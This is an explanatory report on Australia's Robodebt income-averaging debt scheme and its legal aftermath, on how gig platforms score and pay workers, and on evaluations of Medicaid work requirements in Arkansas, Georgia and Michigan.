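People with the same tax record could have quite different histories. Suppose three people each earn A$13,000 in a year, receive A$550 a fortnight in benefits for 13 fortnights and report no earnings in those fortnights.

| When the person earned the money | Actual overpayment | Debt under averaging |
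|---|---|---|
| Only in the fortnights off benefit | A$0 | A$2,275 |
| Evenly through the year | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |
| Only in the fortnights on benefit | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |

The rule gives the right answer only for the person with steady earnings. It produces a debt that the first person does not owe and lets the third person keep more than half of the overpayment.

If the first person's employer had given the exact dates of her job, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing in the others, and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. An expert who reported to the royal commission explains on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

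### The savings target and the legal advice

The government wanted the scheme to save money. The conservative coalition elected in 2013 had made budget control one of its main promises. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at Human Services proposed the scheme in this political climate. It became the largest part of a package in the May 2015 budget that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

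The department had found 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records for three financial years, and expected reviews of them to save A$1.1 billion before costs. That is about A$1,270 per mismatch, including those with an innocent explanation. The department was thus using a mismatch as a proxy for an overpayment. The royal commission also noted that officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably found most of the overpaid money.

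The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy and law, had warned Human Services about the method. In late 2014, Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly earnings. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told Morrison and the human services minister, Marise Payne, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legislative changes.

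By early March, the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The royal commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed fundamentally, since the number of reviews was the same and the expected savings had barely changed. A law to permit averaging would have had to change the terms of benefits people had received years earlier, and the commission thought it would have met strong opposition.

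The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. He knew that the plan involved averaging and that his department had said it needed legislation, but he did not ask why that advice had apparently been reversed.

### Fewer checks and a reversed burden of proof

Most of the savings depended on reducing staff involvement. Human Services wanted people to deal with their cases online, so it deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters and told officers to send callers to the website. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department fully introduced the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating those trials, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

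Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from officials to the people said to owe money, who sometimes had to account for earnings from five or more years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Letters often went to old postal addresses or online accounts that people no longer checked. Anyone who did not reply was assessed by default. Replying could also produce a false debt, because the website asked people to confirm their employer and the total they had earned. The woman in the example could truthfully confirm A$13,000, and the department would then average it. Nobody warned people about the averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had a debt based on averaging, 99,404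 people in all.

The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name differed between the two sets of records. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not easily find these mistakes.

Human Services collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. Some people first heard of a debt from a collector. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting on families who had received demands at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. Beach writes that many deaths connected to a Robodebt have been documented. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

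Irregular earnings are hard to report, and some of the people pursued had been overpaid. Income averaging could not identify them or show how much they owed, and nobody knows how many of the genuine debts were large enough to cover the cost of recovering them.

### How the scheme survived its critics

The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, in December 2016 to explain that averaging produced wrong debts. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers defended it in the media. The commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the press to discourage criticism.

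The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry into the scheme. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" if a person did not supply better information. The opinion cited no legislation or court ruling. Officials gave it to the Ombudsman but at first left out the 2014 advice.

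When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax figures. The commission found this untrue, because the plan had always included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report when critics questioned the scheme.

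People could also ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, to cancel a debt. Shorten, who became the minister for government services after the 2022 election, says the tribunal questioned averaging from 2016 onwards. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful.

Human Services followed the tribunal's instructions in each case but continued to average other people's earnings. The law required officials to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, and the department could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong. An appeal would have tested the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, which made them easier to ignore.

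Other members of the tribunal had accepted averaging. The Canberra Times reports 114 such decisions, though the royal commission found that the members who made them had not considered the relevant legislation. The disagreement among members gave the department another reason to appeal, since a higher ruling could have settled the question.

Several rulings exposed the error, but each helped only the person who had appealed. A fixed rule should be easier to correct than the separate mistakes of many caseworkers, because one ruling can expose an error in thousands of cases. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department did not act on the draft and never asked the firm to finalise it.

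### The Federal Court cases of 2019

Two women's challenges in the Federal Court forced the government to change its position. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers warned Human Services in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt because her income had varied. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence instead of defending the method and risking a ruling against it. The new figure was zero, which the department hoped would end the case, but it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion.

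The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer claim debts based on averaging alone. It then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax information could not by itself satisfy an official that a person owed money. The judge did not have to decide between competing arguments because the government had already conceded.

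A class action on behalf of everyone affected began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the claim about money it had wrongly collected. The government then agreed to cancel the debts and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960.

### Settlements and costs

The refunds returned what people had paid but did not compensate them for stress or other losses. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and in June 2021 the court approved a payment of about A$112 million. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

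The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two claimants sought to appeal against the settlement so that they could sue for misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew, or did not care, that they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm. The two sides agreed a new settlement in 2025, with no admission of liability, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. No court has therefore decided whether officials committed misfeasance, though Beach thought the case was stronger for the period after the scheme's problems became widely known in 2017.

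The government will pay up to A$475 million in further compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The claimants' litigation funder, which helped pay for the appeal, sought A$71.25 million of the compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*. Beach allowed it A$35 million. Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment.

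| Claimant | Fixed payment | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Paid some or all of an unlawful debt, and paid more than they owed | A$1,750 | None |
| Paid nothing, or owed at least as much as they paid | A$1,000 | Proof of financial loss or other harm |
| Received a letter, but officials worked out the debt from information the person supplied | Nothing | Not applicable |

Claimants who are individually assessed can receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress that followed from a financial loss. Relatives and others close to someone whose death a Robodebt helped to cause can also claim if the death made them psychiatrically ill. All of these claims require evidence, and one objector told the court that many victims had no records because they had been too poor to seek medical help at the time. Beach responded to such objections by saying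 that the settlement as a whole was fair and that the money was limited.

People also had to register, which they had not needed to do for the first settlement. The government had claimed unlawful debts from 433,000 people, and about 116,000 people had registered by the main deadline in March 2026. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should start in mid-2028.

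The royal commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million setting up, running and winding back the scheme, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. After savings of about A$406 million, the net cost was A$565 million. Money magazine counts the first settlement and the A$30 million budget for the inquiry separately. Adding those, and the new settlement if the government pays all of it, brings the net cost to about A$1.26 billion. The refunds are not an extra cost, because the government had collected that money from the same people.

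### The six referrals

In a sealed part of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reports that the watchdog at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. Its commissioner, Paul Brereton, took no part because he had a conflict of interest with one of the six.

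The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the report of its completed investigation, *Operation Myrtleford*, on 11 March 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

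The other four were Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert of Social Services. Investigators found that none of them had engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The royal commission's finding that Morrison failed in his duty to cabinet still stands, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

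The watchdog did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Important admissions from the investigation also could not be used in a criminal trial.

The watchdog also made no recommendations, because it considered the royal commission's proposals on the budget process and the Ombudsman sufficient and said the government had implemented them. These include requiring every budget proposal to state whether it needs new legislation, and giving departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The royal commission also proposed that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules and give people a clear way to seek review. Publishing the rule would have helped people check their debts, but would not have been enough to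 stop Robodebt, because officials knew about the legal problem with averaging before the scheme began.

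## What platform workers' pay records show

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms decide what people will earn next based partly on how each person has worked so far, whereas the Dutch and Australian cases concerned money already received. Platforms publish little about their scores, so most of the evidence comes from court cases, interviews, surveys and records workers obtained about themselves.

### What platforms score and what a score changes

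Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) covers seven companies in the United States: Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Shipt, Favor and Amazon Flex. It draws on interviews with 95 workers, a survey of 127 workers in Texas and the companies' policies. Most of the companies track which offers a worker accepts, refuses or cancels, whether deliveries arrive on time, and how customers rate the work. Instacart also measures how fast workers pick groceries, and Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex record how drivers brake and accelerate.

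| What a worker's record can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Which jobs they are offered | Shipt offers its best-paid orders to the shoppers with the highest average over their last 50 ratings |
| How soon they see a job | Instacart gives priority at nearby stores to shoppers who complete 200 orders in three months and keep a rating of 4.7 |
| When they work | Amazon Flex lets drivers in its top three reward levels list the days, times and warehouses they prefer |
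| Bonuses | Uber offered a San Francisco driver $150 extra for 50 trips in four days, or $270 for 70 |
| Whether the account stays open | Uber, Lyft and DoorDash require a minimum customer rating |

The platforms calculate pay separately for each job. Amazon Flex pays a flat hourly rate, but the other six companies use formulas that workers cannot see. Uber and Lyft both declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of factors in their formulas.

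Bonuses can make badly paid work look worth accepting. DoorDash promised Mae D., a courier in Oregon, $600 if she completed 250 deliveries in two months. She accepted a 60-mile round trip that paid $10 and cost $33.60 at the federal mileage rate, because refusing too many orders would have lost her the bonus. Her records show that, after car costs, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, about the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it.

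### The Deliveroo ranking in Bologna

An Italian court case gives the clearest account of how one of these scores worked. Three trade unions in Bologna sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in December 2019 over how its riders booked shifts. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) explains the system and the ruling.

Deliveroo estimated how many riders it would need in the coming week and opened that number of shifts for booking. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., so the last group chose from the remaining shifts.

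The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift, did not cancel it at least 24 hours ahead, and failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start. Participation counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food. Both covered the rider's last 14 working days.

Suppose a rider with a top score has booked a Friday evening shift and joins a strike that afternoon. She loses reliability points for not logging in and participation points for missing a peak period. The following week she may have to book at 5 p.m., when other riders may already have taken the weekend evening shifts. She then has fewer chances to work the hours that would restore her score.

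The judge ruled at the end of December 2020 that the system indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike, meaning that a rule that looked neutral put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law prohibits discrimination based on beliefs, and the judge held that this protection covered trade union activity. Deliveroo argued that strikers could log in and then deliver nothing, but logging in would have required them to travel to the work area, which the judge considered incompatible with a strike.

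A witness said Deliveroo could stop a rider's score from falling after an accident that affected consecutive shifts, or when the app failed. It made no such allowance for strikes, illness or a sick child. The judge ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling. Deliveroo had offered no evidence of how the algorithm actually worked, which counted against it under discrimination law. As a result, the case shows how the rule could affect a striker, but not how much income riders lost.

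Deliveroo stopped using the system on 2 November 2020, before the ruling. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* quotes a spokesperson who called it a "historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used in Italy or elsewhere.

Other platforms still use scores to ration desirable work, though they more often rank offers than shifts. Amazon Flex's preferred delivery blocks are the closest current equivalent to the Bologna system. DoorDash couriers who choose hourly pay may refuse only one offer an hour. Online freelancing sites rank people in search results, and on Upwork a "Job Success Score" affects where a freelancer appears, according to *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026).

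Ranking of this kind is harder to contest. A Bologna rider knew her booking time, but a freelancer who gets no invitations cannot tell whether the cause is her ranking, weak demand or her own prices. Wang suggests that platforms keep dated records of ranking changes and of the work available at the time. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives many workers a right to explanation and review.

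### The study of Uber's pay in Britain

Britain's data protection law lets people request a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested drivers' data from Uber with their signed authorisation. Uber typically sent more than 40 files for each driver. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combines the files of 258 volunteers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Most of the drivers worked in London. Drivers and organisers helped the University of Oxford researchers choose what to measure.

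Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by the summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the route, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

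Uber counts drivers as working from the moment they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated pay both ways, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
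| Hourly pay, without waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Hourly pay in the year after the change was 14% lower if waiting counts as work and 3% lower if it does not. The figures imply that the share of logged-in time drivers spent carrying passengers or on their way to collect them fell from about 60% to about 53%. Uber pays only for trips and the drive to the pickup, so extra waiting drivers cost it very little.

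The mean share per trip supports Uber's statement that its cut has stayed at 25%, but the company can still keep more than 25% of total fares. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, compared with £10 under a fixed 25% commission. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, and that drivers earned less per minute on them. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

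The rise from £8.47 to £11.70 probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20% for the first year of that period. Prices in Britain also rose by roughly a fifth between the two periods, and the paper does not say whether it adjusted these two figures for inflation.

Of the 114 people who drove throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and did not clearly differ in hours worked or experience, but those whose hourly pay rose tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. That could mean that Uber rewards acceptance, or that people accept more trips when Uber offers them better ones.

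Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on more than 60 facts about each trip in one year and used it to predict pay in the next. Before 2023 this mostly worked well, except when the pandemic began. The model trained on 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. A model trained on 2023 did well on 2024, so pay had not become random, but drivers had to learn a new pattern, which Uber could change again.

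### Uber's response and the limits of the sample

Uber said it did not recognise the figures. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company said that British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that every driver receives a weekly summary of how fares were split. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people are driving or they are driving for longer. Uber could settle the question by publishing average pay per logged-in hour, which its statement did not include.

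The sample is weak evidence about all of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. People who ask an advocacy group to obtain their data may be unhappier with Uber than others, and a driver who has just had a bad year has more reason to ask. Comparing the same 114 people before and after dynamic pricing removes permanent differences between volunteers and other drivers, but not the bias from drivers volunteering after a bad year. Changes in passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could also explain part of the fall in pay, and Binns and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of dynamic pricing.

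In the United States, even Uber's average share of fares is in dispute. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), from the workers' rights group NELP, gives 42%, up from 32% before the company began setting pay trip by trip. Consumer Reports had volunteers book rides, matched them with selected drivers, and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5%. Uber puts its own share at around 20%, partly because it subtracts the cost of insuring drivers. It also objects that the volunteers and drivers in the Consumer Reports test were in the same room, which reduced the drivers' pay because they had no distance to travel to the pickup. This objection does not apply to NELP's figure, which comes from a study of drivers' data.

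### Customers' ratings

Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports that 85% of customers give workers five stars. This is evidence of inflated ratings, though it does not show how fast they rose. Platforms' minimum average ratings give customers a reason to inflate their scores. A customer who knows that a worker needs an average of 4.7 will give five stars for any acceptable job and four stars as a complaint.

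A few low ratings can matter a great deal. If a worker's other ratings are all five stars, three one-star ratings in 50 leave an average of 4.76, and a fourth lowers it to 4.68. Sixteen four-star ratings in 50 also give an average of 4.68. Elizabeth S., a Shipt shopper in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that she usually made $200 on a Sunday but made less than $150 after two customers gave her four stars. Shipt rejected her appeal against one of the ratings. Another shopper received one star because the shop had run out of much of what the customer wanted.

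The best evidence on race comes from a 2025 study in *Nature* by Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles, who analysed nearly 70,000 ratings from an unnamed platform. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*. A gap that size would appear if seven in every hundred customers gave one worker four stars but would have given another five. Because the platform paid higher-rated workers a larger share of the revenue from later jobs, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned, the Rotman School of Management reports.

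The platform then replaced the five stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared, according to *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' summary. This alone does not prove prejudice, because a two-point scale would also hide a small but real difference in the quality of work. Prejudice is the likelier explanation because, in the researchers' online experiments, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale.

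Evidence on sex is more limited. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study that found signs that customers of an American restaurant chain discriminated by both race and sex, but the chain's staff were not platform workers. Ravanera, in *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*, says researchers still need to test whether a simpler scale would also reduce bias against women, older workers and disabled people.

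### Mistaken deactivations

A low rating reduces a worker's income, and deactivation stops it. Of the 127 platform workers in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, 40 said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. A third of the 40 received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal.

Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate in account closures, but the survey can't measure that rate. The researchers recruited people through social media and at restaurants, supermarkets and airports, where workers whose accounts had reopened were easier to find than those who had lost their accounts for good. This would exaggerate the share of mistakes. Some of those who never managed to appeal may also have been innocent, which would understate it. The number of accounts platforms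 close and restore each year would be a better guide, but the companies don't publish those figures.

Median earnings in the same survey were $5.12 an hour, nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage. That figure deducts workers' expenses and the benefits an employer would normally provide, and it is based on what workers said they earned.

Mistakes have cost individual workers income. In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C., a shopper in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries had been late and that she must take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in more than 60 that month. She took the course because that seemed easier than appealing, but Shipt deactivated her, saying she had not completed it. She had to take it twice more, and estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars that week. Favor closed another woman's account for a week, until she proved that she had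 made a delivery. By then she was behind on her rent.

Identity checks also cause errors. Several platforms compare a worker's selfie with a photograph on file. A British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost their accounts, apparently because the software failed to recognise them. American government tests in 2019 found that such software more often fails to recognise women and people with darker skin. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a person is always involved in ending a Flex driver's work. Human review helps only if the reviewer checks other evidence, as Favor's staff eventually did.

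### Wage discrimination or better matching?

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues that platforms practise algorithmic wage discrimination, using data about individual workers to pay them different rates for similar work. She compares the work to gambling, because drivers use time and fuel in the hope of a good fare or bonus without knowing the odds. Binns and colleagues' findings on unequal and unfamiliar pay support this comparison. It is harder to establish whether Uber sets pay according to each driver's own behaviour.

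The concern is that a platform could learn the lowest pay each person will accept. Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip. One nearby driver usually refuses anything below £14, and another, who is behind on her rent, accepts £10. If the platform offers the trip to the second driver for £10, it keeps £10 instead of £6. It can get the same result without setting personal prices by sending poorly paid trips to people who tend to take them.

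Uber says in its privacy notice that it matches drivers with passengers partly on how likely the driver is to accept, and DoorDash says it tries to predict which offers a courier will take. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that its focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". These statements make personal pricing plausible but do not prove that Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip. Proving that would require records of the same trip being offered to different drivers at the same time, and Binns and colleagues' records cover only the trips that their volunteers took.

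Economists who defend flexible pay argue that it helps match drivers with passengers. Under a fixed rate, a five-minute trip might pay £5 even if the pickup is 15 minutes away, so a driver would sensibly refuse it. If the platform can offer £8, the passenger gets a car and the driver gets a worthwhile job. Higher pay can also draw drivers to an area where a concert has just ended. When Uber introduced upfront fares in American cities in 2022, it argued that drivers would benefit from seeing the pay and the destination before accepting. It expected them to earn more on short trips and less on long ones, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

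That argument supports pay that varies with place, time and distance, but not pay that varies with a driver's past willingness to accept low pay, or a rule against asking what the passenger paid. Better matching should also have reduced drivers' waiting time, other things being equal, but in the British records they waited more. An influx of new drivers could explain the longer waits, and passengers may have benefited from shorter waits, which the study did not measure.

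Workers' main protection against a bad price is the freedom to refuse an offer, and acceptance scores penalize them for using it. The DoorDash programme that Human Rights Watch examined gave priority for the best-paid orders to couriers who accepted at least 70% of offers. A courier who gets 100 offers and turns down the worst 40 loses that priority, even if all 40 would have lost her money.

### What a platform score measures

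Platform scores combine several things that a contribution scheme would need to keep apart.

| Part of the score | What it mostly reflects | What else can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders completed on time | Usefulness to the company and its customers | Traffic, understaffed shops, disability |
| Customers' ratings | Service, as customers see it | Prejudice, items out of stock |
| Logging in for booked shifts | Compliance | Illness, childcare, strikes |
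| Availability at peak times | Usefulness to the company, when it needs workers | Family duties, other jobs |
| Offers accepted | Willingness to work at the price offered | Low pay, distant pickups |

The number of orders completed on time comes closest to measuring contribution, because each order means somebody received a meal or a parcel. But if a courier spends ten minutes helping a frail customer carry shopping inside, the score records only that the courier's next order was late. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about jobs with several parts applies here too.

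Acceptance rate is the measure furthest from contribution. If a platform doubled its pay, couriers would accept more offers and their scores would rise, though they would be no better at their jobs. The score depends on what the company pays as well as on the worker. The same would be true of a public fund that set the payment for each approved task and scored people on how many they took. If it paid too little for night-time care, fewer people would take that work, and the fund would record those who declined as contributing less.

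## Evaluations of schemes that tie benefits to logged activity

Conditionality requires people to do and record a set amount of activity to keep a benefit or use a public service. It is the closest governments have come to allocating benefits by individual contribution, but these schemes mostly count hours or tasks, and an hour usually counts the same whether or not it helps anyone. The best evidence comes from Arkansas, where researchers could compare people subject to the requirement with similar people who were not.

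### Arkansas in 2018

In June 2018 Arkansas, with federal permission, became the first state to put a work requirement into Medicaid. Federal officials argued that such rules could improve health and help people out of poverty. Enrollees aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on paid work, job search, job training or community service, or qualify for an exemption. They had to report every month on a website. Anyone who fell short or failed to report for three months in a year lost coverage. The state had removed about 18,000 people by the time a federal judge halted the scheme in spring 2019, ruling that it did not serve Medicaid's main purpose.

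Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed 5,955 low-income adults by telephone in late 2016 or late 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with other age groups in the state, then made the same comparison in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, which had no work requirement in force. Because Arkansas buys private marketplace insurance for many Medicaid enrollees, they counted Medicaid and marketplace coverage together.

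| Group | Covered in 2016 | Covered in 2018 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other three states, aged 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other three states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

Coverage among the targeted Arkansans changed 10.7 points less favourably than among other ages in the state, while the same age group in the comparison states did 2.7 points better than other ages. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjusting for education, sex and similar factors. The margin of error is wide, from 3.2 to 23.3 points, but the state's records point to a similar figure, since Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people by December 2018, about 12% of the 140,000 low-income adults in that age group. The share without any insurance rose by 7.1 points, so many of those who lost Medicaid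 did not get other insurance.

Employment did not measurably change. The survey estimate was a fall of 1.1 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 8.7 to a rise of 6.5, so a modest gain is possible. There was little room for one, though, because nearly 97% of the targeted group already did enough to meet the requirement or should have been exempt before the rule began.

Individual survey answers could not be matched to the state's list of removals, but they allow a rough estimate of how many people lost coverage wrongly. In 2018, 3.9% of the targeted group, or about 5,500 of 140,000 people, neither met the activity requirement nor qualified for an exemption. Even if the state removed all of them, about 12,500 of the 18,000 removals (70%) would have been wrong. People may have exaggerated how much they worked, and only 14% of those contacted completed the survey. But the true share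 of people falling short would have to be more than three times as high to account for all the removals.

### How people who met the rule lost coverage

Most of the 18,000 never submitted a report. A third of covered people aged 30 to 49 had not heard of the requirement, and 44% of the targeted group did not know whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people the state had told to report were doing so regularly. The most common reason for not reporting was that people thought they had not done enough to meet the requirement. Only 22 people in the survey gave this reason, and all 22 had met the requirement according to their other answers. Others had no internet access or found the process confusing.

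To limit paperwork, Arkansas used existing data on jobs and disabilities to excuse two-thirds of enrollees from reporting, so the coverage losses came mainly from the remaining third. The state accepted reports only through a website until December 2018, when it added a telephone option.

Sommers, Chen and colleagues interviewed another 2,706 people in late 2019 for *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*. Only 11% of Arkansans said they would choose to report through a website on a computer, while most preferred a smartphone or a telephone call. About a third of those who had dropped out of coverage in the previous year had changed their address or phone number, and fewer than half of these had told the state.

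Coverage had mostly recovered after the court order, and employment had still not risen 18 months after the rule began. Of 117 people who had lost coverage in the previous year, half had serious problems paying medical debts, 56% had delayed care because of the cost and 64% had delayed taking medicines. Some would have lost coverage without the rule, for instance because their income rose, so these figures describe the harm of losing insurance for any reason.

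Running the scheme cost an estimated $26.1 million, or about $1,450 for each person removed. Little of the effort went into removing obstacles to work. Of the few people in the survey who had not met the rule, 28% wanted a job, and most of those said training or transport would help. Sommers and colleagues describe a Montana programme as more successful than Arkansas's referrals. It offers unemployed Medicaid enrollees career advice, tuition and help with transport, with no reporting and no penalty.

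### Georgia and Michigan

*The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* lists only Arkansas and Georgia as having put Medicaid work requirements into effect before the 2025 budget law, with Georgia's programme, Pathways, starting in July 2023. Pathways extended Medicaid to poor adults without a disability, most of whom had not been eligible before, if they could document 80 hours of activity a month. Just over 4,000 people had joined after a year, far fewer than the tens of thousands the state had planned for.

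Losses in Georgia are harder to see than in Arkansas because a person who gives up on the application never appears in a list of removals, and the figures do not distinguish people with no record of their hours from people who did nothing. Caring for a child did not count until 2025, when the state added care for children under six and dropped monthly reporting. Federal auditors reported that year that Georgia had spent about twice as much on administering the programme as on health care for the people in it.

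Michigan is the best test of whether a better-designed reporting system would help. The state tried to make its letters and forms easy to use, and *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements* reports focus groups with the trained helpers who guided enrollees through them. The helpers liked the materials but said that people still struggled because they lacked internet access, a phone or transport. They expected many to lose coverage. Few of the helpers had yet helped anyone report hours, and their prediction was never tested because a court halted the scheme before the state had removed anyone from coverage.

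### The American requirement due in January 2027

The 2025 budget law created a national work requirement for adults aged 19 to 64 who receive Medicaid through the expansion that most states adopted, nearly 20 million people. Supporters want to move people towards work and expect to save about $300 billion over a decade. Much of that saving depends on fewer people having coverage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, projected that its rule would reduce enrolment by 2.3 million in the 2027 fiscal year and by more than 3 million in later years, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*.

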